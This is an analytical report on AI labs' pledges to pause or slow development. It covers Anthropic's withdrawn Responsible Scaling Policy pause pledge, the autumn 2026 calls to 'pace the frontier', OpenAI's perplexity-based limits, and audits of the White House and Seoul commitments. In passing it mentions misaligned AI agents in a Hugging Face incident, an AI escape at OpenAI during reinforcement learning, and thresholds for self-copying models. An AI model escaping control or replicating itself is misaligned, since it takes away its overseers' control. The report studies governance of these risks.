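Pauses can also be misused. A leading lab could report a false alarm to stop others from catching up, and a lab that is behind could do so to gain time. If labs are allowed to keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, their models may suddenly become much more capable when it ends. Alaga and Schuett left the hardest definitions to later work, including how dangerous a capability must be to cause a pause and how similar another lab's model must be for that lab to pause too. Any real agreement would have to settle both, and each lab would have an incentive to define "similar" in a way that excluded its own models.

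Competition law is the other main obstacle. European Union law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Rivals who agree to stop making a product for a while are doing something these laws exist to prevent, even if they have an excellent reason. American courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence.

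Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest that labs make their promises without discussing them with each other and let an auditor report when a model has failed. They also advise labs to avoid explicit limits on price or output and not to retaliate against companies that stay out. This advice favours separate public promises, like those in Anthropic's appendix, over a negotiated pact. But such promises are weaker, because the labs can't agree on common definitions or punish one that breaks its promise.

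In 2023 the two researchers thought fears of China catching up during a pause were overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models. That reason is weaker now. They also expected pauses to be too short for China to gain much, which is still a reasonable argument for a pause of a few weeks but a much less convincing one for a pause of six months.

### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

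On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which took its central phrase from a July statement by AI company employees. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that a more capable group of AI agents, as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, could cause catastrophic damage.

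Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, whatever its rivals did, but the other two steps required cooperation from other companies or governments.

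The heads of the other leading labs responded within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the essay pointed in the right direction but said "the details need working through". Altman went furthest of the three, saying that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators and didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

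Amodei was more cautious about the law, writing that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support. The two positions are compatible, because a lab can slow itself down or admit evaluators on its own, but a joint limit on how fast everyone may go is much closer to what competition law forbids. According to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, members of Congress had already written an antitrust bill that the labs had asked for, but the bill due for a vote that week was about electricity costs.

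The evaluators could make promises between competitors much easier to believe. If the same organisation worked inside several labs, it could tell each lab whether the others were keeping their promises, without revealing the others' secrets. This would resemble Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, except that the evaluators would have no power to call a pause. Amodei wrote that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

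### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. He also announced several measures that Anthropic was taking on its own.

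For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. The waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident caused the delay, and that Amodei wanted the company "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Parekh adds that the release pause will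 last until the filters that catch misuse improve, and that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

None of these measures depends on what a competitor does, so Anthropic did more on its own than its competitor clauses clearly required. But according to Parekh's summary, Amodei called them experiments and not permanent commitments. The 14-day wait has a trigger and a specific action, and it would be a good advance commitment if Anthropic promised to keep it, but for now the company could drop it without breaking a promise.

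Anthropic's 14-day wait probably has little effect. If a lab trained a new frontier model every three months, 14 days would be about 15 percent of the time between models, and researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. He evidently thinks a much longer wait would be right if every lab had to observe it, so the difference roughly measures how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone.

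### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI's proposals came closer to a promise between rivals. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. This is an if-then commitment with a series of thresholds shared by all labs.

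Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of writing. If a model is as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, its perplexity is 10. More exactly, if the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next at each of *N* points, its loss is

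*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

where the last term is for the *N*th point. Its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a loss of about 2.30, and a perplexity of 8 to a loss of about 2.08. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

A trigger like this is attractive because it is a single number a lab can measure before it releases a model, or even finishes training it. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which he acknowledged give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). But competitors need such a picture before they can make promises that depend on each other's progress.

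On 30 November Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on the limits and would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. Somebody would still have to work out which perplexity corresponds to a given advantage over people, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

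Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) found three drawbacks to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, labs can easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and doesn't count towards the limit.

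The last point is serious because a lab that had reached its limit could keep making the same pretrained model better at writing code or hacking. The September escape at OpenAI happened during reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have stopped that run. Pachocki did propose using other measurements too, so Kaplan's criticism is mainly a reason not to rely only on the most convenient one.

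### Promises and recommendations

The leaders of four rival companies had endorsed a slowdown, but they had bound themselves to very little.

| Company | What it did or promised by itself | What it recommended for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promised embedded evaluators and began working with them; introduced the 14-day wait, training delay and release pause as experiments | A law with the five elements, including a wait of 60 to 90 days; coordination among democracies and with China |
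| OpenAI | Said it would bring in embedded evaluators; published its perplexity figures | Common limits tied to safety milestones; federal safety standards |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific in Hassabis's response | The general direction of Amodei's essay |
| SpaceX | Nothing specific in Musk's response | The general direction of Amodei's essay |

None of these labs appears to have promised to stop at a named limit if certain other labs publicly promise the same, though that promise would follow most naturally from their shared position. Each could make it without negotiating. The first lab to do so would not have to stop until the others joined, and outsiders could see which labs were unwilling.

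### What the sceptics say

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Not doing so, he wrote, would show that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control (quoted by Berkowitz). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, also said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. Anthropic partly met this challenge with its measures in November. But Sacks and Johnson ignore the difference between what a lab can realistically do alone and what it could do if its rivals had to join in.

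Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, takes that difference more seriously. He thinks the labs see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also expected investors to discourage restraint, and AI stocks did fall after the September statements. Yet Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and the training delay. This suggests that a lab's shares don't always fall when it slows down a little, though one morning's trading doesn't prove much, and investors may have decided that such short delays would hardly affect profits.

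Others object to who is proposing the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A limit that holds all labs where they are benefits the leader, whatever its motives. That is a good reason to let someone else set the limits, but it doesn't show that there should be none. Amodei's second essay asks for legislation, though Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside his company.

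Competition from China limits how far any of these promises can go. Amodei wrote in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, projects that have not slowed down will overtake them. If the lead is six to twelve months, American labs could gain at most that much time by agreeing among themselves, and they would be wise to slow down by less because they can't measure the lead exactly. In his November essay he rejected a pause altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

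In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but rejects the reasoning behind Anthropic's strategy. Amodei, like Karnofsky, hopes for a "race to the top", with a leading lab setting the standard. Mowshowitz replies that a leading lab also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, every lab could keep a promise to match its rivals' precautions and still be unsafe.

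## Why did Anthropic withdraw its pledge to pause, and did it break a promise?

In September 2023, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build models faster than it could meet its own safety rules for them. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, through either more computing power or better methods. Unlike Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, which depend on what its rivals do, this pledge depended almost entirely on Anthropic itself.

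The rules were grouped into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels used by laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its 2023 models at level 2. A level 3 model was one that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal and expensive for states to steal. Before deploying it, Anthropic had to have experts attack the model and find no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic left level 4 to be defined later.

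Anthropic expected these rules to be "difficult, binding constraints". Economists call a constraint binding if it limits what someone does, so the phrase need not mean that the company had committed itself permanently. But other statements encouraged readers to think it had. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the company's policy and said the company was adopting its protocols "unilaterally". A footnote to the policy rejected the most obvious excuse, saying that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

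### A wider escape clause

The 2023 policy did have an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The company's example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to prevent it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, traces the clause's history.

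Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" protections. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

Suppose a rival starts selling a model with weak filters that can talk a novice through making a biological weapon. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic would still have had to hold back a similar model, unless catastrophe was close and its own AI could help avert it. Under the second wording, the rival's release could be reason enough for Anthropic to release its own. The exception had widened from emergencies to ordinary competition, although Zvi Mowshowitz thinks even the second wording read as if it were meant only for emergencies.

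Under the wider clause, Anthropic still had to stop if it reached the threshold well ahead of other developers, because the clause applied only when another developer was at or close to the threshold.

### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | A duty to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
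| Level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Kept |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher capability levels, but never defined in detail | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risks of misalignment | No such duty, though Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground |
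| Safety goals | Requirements tied to each level | A public Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Risk assessment | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report on all public models, and some internal ones, every three to six months |

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. The change affects what it will do next. Under the old policy, it started with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts with more modest ones and will raise them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The burden of proof used to fall on whoever at Anthropic wanted to drop a safeguard, and now falls on whoever wants a stronger one, often with poor information about other labs.

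In April Anthropic added a sentence saying it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. This may have reassured readers who thought Anthropic had ruled out pausing, but it didn't commit Anthropic to anything, since any company is free to pause.

### Would a lone pause make the world safer?

Anthropic mainly argues that the risk depends on all developers, and that if one pauses alone, careless developers set the pace. It gives the same argument for its competitor clauses. Anthropic adds that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, but concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

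One lab pausing alone can reduce the risk of a catastrophe even though that risk depends on every lab. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five labs has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.6 percent. If one lab stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 7.8 percent. The pause fails to reduce the total risk only if it makes the other four labs more dangerous, for example by raising the risk from each to 2.5 percent, which brings the total back to about 9.6 percent.

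So the argument depends on how the other labs would respond if Anthropic stopped. They might become more reckless without a careful competitor to set an example and share its research. Or they might race a little less, with one fewer rival close behind. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told *Time*, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that it made no sense to stop if others were going ahead and Anthropic was not "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". In the example, Anthropic adds no risk only if its presence makes the other labs safer by enough to offset its own 2 percent.

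Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they think a pause by Anthropic alone would have been a credible sign that it took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. They doubt that a report calling the risk unacceptable would have the same effect if the company did not pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that in today's politics people would dismiss a pause as alarmism, and that competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also doubts that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would welcome the chance to get ahead. If he is right, an offer to pause together would fail too.

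Karnofsky's pessimism comes partly from what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade others to act. But it activated its level 3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that its models were dangerous, which made it hard to demand that others do the same.

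One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that the ambiguity was a reason for more caution, because if nobody can measure the danger, no lab knows what is safe to build. Another, writing below Mowshowitz's essay, thought that models were only just becoming dangerous enough for an alarm to make sense. This commenter said Anthropic could have announced that its old commitments were about to take effect and that no company could tell whether its models were safe, and then asked governments or the other labs to step in. The commenter thought Anthropic had no reason to expect a consensus before it had made a public sacrifice to create one.

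Later events partly support each side. The response to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 showed that people would listen to a warning from Anthropic, though rival labs committed to very little. Anthropic's training delay in November suggests that it can manage a short pause on its own, but Karnofsky feared that the old requirements might have required a pause of years.

Another objection, from game theory, is that a commitment is also meant to influence others before its trigger arrives, so it shouldn't be judged only by whether a pause would help once the race has started. This is true of commitments in general, but it is a weak defense of the 2023 pledge, which was close to the unconditional promise in the earlier payoff model and so gave rivals no reason to slow down.

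### The temptation not to find danger

Karnofsky says the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to overlook danger. At the higher thresholds for biological weapons and automated research, people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that the strictest such standard is "currently not possible" to meet. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have meant a pause, which would have greatly harmed the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done little good for anyone else. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready. He doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable judgment, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

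The commenter who asked for more caution found this alarming. They argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to misjudge its models, the company may not be fit to govern itself, and that removing the pause leaves it free to release models that really are dangerous. They also expected the conflict between safety and profit to grow. Karnofsky replied that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

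In both accounts, the weakness is that a penalty for breaking a promise does little if the lab can avoid it by deciding that the trigger hasn't occurred. Anthropic could have dealt with this by making the consequence milder or by giving the decision to someone with no stake in it, and it chose the milder consequence. An outside judge would have removed the temptation to decide in the lab's favor and left the promise intact, but a judge who ordered a pause of several years would probably have faced the same demands to rewrite the policy.

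Williams and Freund point out that the escape clause would not have solved the problem, because it would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even if they added a lot. They see three choices: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and invoke the clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last. Karnofsky considered holding the new policy in reserve until Anthropic needed the clause. He decided against it because staff would have had two conflicting plans, and because abandoning the pledge at the last moment would have taught other labs that they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

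The timing was still awkward. Anthropic had set a threshold for models that could replace an entry-level researcher, and had to make a safety case when a model crossed it. It abolished both the threshold and that duty two weeks after admitting, in a February assessment, that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, so the assessment can't have been the original reason for it. But outsiders can't tell how much being close to the threshold affected the final decision.

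In November Anthropic declared that it had met the new threshold for automated research. This is what we would expect from Karnofsky's argument, since the declaration no longer required a general pause. However, Anthropic made the declaration in filings for a share sale, where a company can face legal trouble for hiding a risk from investors. Fear of lawsuits may have encouraged the disclosure as much as the new policy did.

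### The regulation that did not follow

Anthropic had never expected to meet the highest standards alone. It hoped that by the time it needed them, governments would see the danger and help. In its announcement of version 3.0, it wrote that governments had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussions of safety had made little progress at the US federal level. It counted as successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such frameworks.

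Williams and Freund accept that the politics are difficult, but they think that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should campaign harder for it. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes argues that a leading lab helps to create political will. The commenter says Amodei spent years telling the public that a pause was unrealistic, and that his company then cited the lack of support for one.

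Karnofsky observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz replies that, by this reasoning, a lab that drops a demanding commitment also removes a precedent for the law. The strength of that objection depends on whether anyone would have copied the pledge. By February 2026 no government had required labs to pause in the way Anthropic had promised. Amodei's proposals for legislation that autumn partly answered the complaint about campaigning, but he still rejected a general pause.

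### Is amending a policy the same as breaking it?

Anthropic did not violate the wording of its pledge. Nobody has shown that it trained or released a model that the old policy would have forbidden, and it changed the text through its board, as the policy allowed. Its defenders say that ignoring the rules on a launch day would be a violation, but that publishing new rules beforehand, with reasons, is how a company is supposed to change its mind. Kaplan denied that Anthropic was making "any kind of U-turn".

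It matters that a lab announces a change instead of secretly ignoring its policy, because people then have a chance to object. But a lab can announce a change and still break a promise. If a man promises to repay a loan on Friday and announces on Thursday that his policy on repayment has changed, his creditor still has a grievance. Whether Anthropic broke a promise in the same way depends on what it led people to expect.

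In 2023 Anthropic said the policy would evolve as it defined the higher levels and made "course corrections to existing levels and safety measures as we learn more". A reader could reasonably take this to mean that the tests and safeguards would change while the promise to stop remained. Karnofsky read it more broadly, and had always thought of the policy as a first attempt. He says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious one if he had known people would treat it as sacred, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

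In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared Anthropic's change to a hypothetical one at his own site. A user asks whether LessWrong might share private messages with outsiders, and Habryka indignantly points to a privacy policy that says it never will. A week later he uses a clause that lets him change the policy, and shares the messages. The user would rightly feel cheated. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the user can't take the messages back, while someone who joined a company for its safety policy can leave. Even so, that employee can't recover the years they already spent there.

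### Who promised what to whom

Habryka bases his complaint on both the policy's text and conversations with Anthropic employees, who he says told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast. He had been asking about an older grievance over the belief that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. He says many employees denied that Anthropic had ever promised this, but told him to hold the company to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

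He cites a written reply by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as evidence. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment from the policy's second page, and accused the critic of not having read it. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and the market's probability had fallen to about zero by April 2026.

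Hubinger says Habryka misread him, and that he was explaining what the policy said and didn't claim it would never change. His original comment can be read that way. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and Hubinger's answer was incomplete at best because it didn't mention that the company could rewrite the conditions.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks the Hubinger quotation is a poor example but accepts much of the wider charge. He wrote that the early text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than Anthropic now holds, and that this "merits criticism". He included himself among those who had acted poorly. His admission is probably the strongest evidence in the dispute, because he supports the new policy and had little to gain by criticizing how the old one was presented.

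The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked Thomas what Anthropic had gained from the impression, and suggested that the company had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the point about regulation because he believed the commitments were meant to show that they worked and so make laws more likely. He declined to discuss fundraising.

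Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in the claims about reliance, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. It is fair to ask for those specifics. Habryka describes in detail what employees said, but gives much less detail about anyone who changed jobs as a result. His clearest example of reliance concerns strategy. He had long argued that no AI company could protect its weights from a determined state, and that Anthropic would have to change its requirements. People answered that it must be possible because Anthropic had committed to it, and they kept making plans that assumed American labs could keep China from getting their models.

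Habryka also thinks the whole field of AI safety relied on such commitments. He estimates that about 60 percent of its people and money went into plans that depended on them, such as designing the tests that would trigger them, when they could have gone into campaigning for direct limits on AI. Karnofsky replied that work on evaluations began before the commitments and has other uses. Habryka withdrew part of his case, lowering his estimate of how much of Anthropic's own safety work was due to the policy to perhaps 15 or 20 percent. The field's reliance is almost impossible to measure, because nobody knows what those people would have done otherwise.

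The two sides disagree less about what Anthropic should have done in 2026. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it. He and Mowshowitz want Anthropic to answer for making the promise and letting people believe it.

The evidence favors the critics. Anthropic did not breach its policy, but it withdrew a promise that it had advertised as unilateral and that its staff had defended as firm. It was also slow to warn anyone. Thomas says staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it that February. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2, which still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The change was only a proposal then, and the board did not approve it until shortly before its release,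 but the company could have told readers that the central promise was under review.

When people say a lab could revise such a policy at any time, Karnofsky replies that this revision took a year of hard work. That much work is a real obstacle, and a better one than most labs have. It delayed the change but gave outsiders no say in it, because nearly all the work took place inside the company.

### Since the withdrawal

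Outside judgments of version 3.0 were mixed. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied it, mainly because of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the same two features but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's statements about the future are now only statements of intent, and asked the company's staff to stop using the word "committed". He credited Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's demands that same week, and said he had more hope for stands labs take now than for those they promise to take later.

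Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. There is little public sign of this so far. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did in 2025, so they can't have got the idea from version 3.0. OpenAI also tightened several of its rules in the autumn after its security incidents. It would be harder to tell if the change had led a lab to decide against promising a pause, because that decision would leave no trace.

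The Roadmap is Anthropic's replacement for the pressure that the pledge created inside the company. Anthropic and Karnofsky both credit the old policy with producing the filters that block help with biological weapons, which required many teams with other priorities to cooperate. Karnofsky thinks that success came mostly from a clear public goal that the leadership supported, and little from the threat of a pause. He therefore wanted ambitious but achievable goals, with embarrassment and poor performance reviews as the penalty for missing them. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them.

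By April Anthropic had met two of the goals. It had launched its research projects on extreme security and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is easy, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Goals that get in the way of a product will be harder to meet.

The Risk Reports have delivered more. Anthropic must use them to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to admit when a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It must also cover internal models that pose significant extra risks, including any it uses for large-scale autonomous research. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained such decisions in a structured way.

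They also warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. METR did review the automated-research sections of both the February and August reports, and found weaknesses in the evidence that the company's own reviewers had missed or accepted. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Under the old policy, a finding that the safeguards were inadequate was supposed to stop the work, but now Anthropic may publish the same finding in a Risk Report and continue.

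## Have labs done what they promised?

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before the pledge required a pause, so nobody found out whether the company would have kept it. Other promises have come due. Some labs had promised to publish a document by a certain date, others to turn on safeguards when a model became too capable, and OpenAI to give a research team a share of its computing power. Outsiders have tried to check whether the labs kept these promises, mostly from what the companies chose to publish.

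### The White House commitments of 2023

In the most detailed check so far, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on eight commitments. Seven companies had signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

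1. have both staff and outsiders red-team their models
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise audio and images made by AI, for example with watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
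7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Few of these commitments are conditional, but the clause that defines which models they cover works a little like a trigger. In July 2023, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything the industry had released, so a company that never surpassed its competitors would never have had to test anything. The White House list from that September instead covers any model more powerful than the company's own best.

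Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. One indicator is whether a company limits access to its weights to people whose jobs require it. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

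OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. They averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

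| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made media | 92% | Half the companies made no such media and got full marks automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen reported what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
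| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The paper gives two figures for weight security because it scores Palantir zero in one part and full marks in another. Weight security ranks last among the commitments under both figures.

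Companies did best on promises that already suited their interests. Every company describes what its models can do, for example, because this also helps sell them. The 92 percent score for marking media is inflated because a company with no image or audio models received four points by default, as many as Apple earned in total.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could have excellent security and score zero because it published nothing about it. It might have good reason not to, since details of its defences would help thieves. But for each security indicator, at least one company published enough to meet it, so the others could probably disclose more.

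A high score doesn't prove much either. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They had no better option, because the commitment is only to "protecting children" and nobody had specified what would be enough. They also could not tell whether the commitments had changed a company's behaviour or whether it would have done the same things anyway.

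The largest gap is in the commitments themselves. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) pointed out that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A lab could find that its model helps people build weapons, release it anyway, and still receive a full score for red-teaming.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, do connect the tests to the decision. The signatories included most of the leading American labs, Mistral in France, Zhipu in China and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. AGORA archives the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

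Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It would explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples, and make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed one. It would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. The companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no measures can keep the risk below the threshold. They also promised to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

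The companies agreed to make if-then commitments, but left each company to set its own "if" conditions later. A company's promise to halt has no content until it publishes its thresholds, and if it sets them high enough, it will never have to halt.

The deadline was much easier to check. Four more companies had joined by then: Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and Minimax. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed in March 2025 that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework and six had published nothing. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original sixteen companies had a framework, although xAI still called its a draft.

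The Midas Project, a watchdog group, was stricter than METR, mainly because it judged what was in the companies' documents as well as counting them. In its tracker, six of the original sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The group's press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), lists Meta and xAI among the companies that missed some part of the promise, though both had published something.

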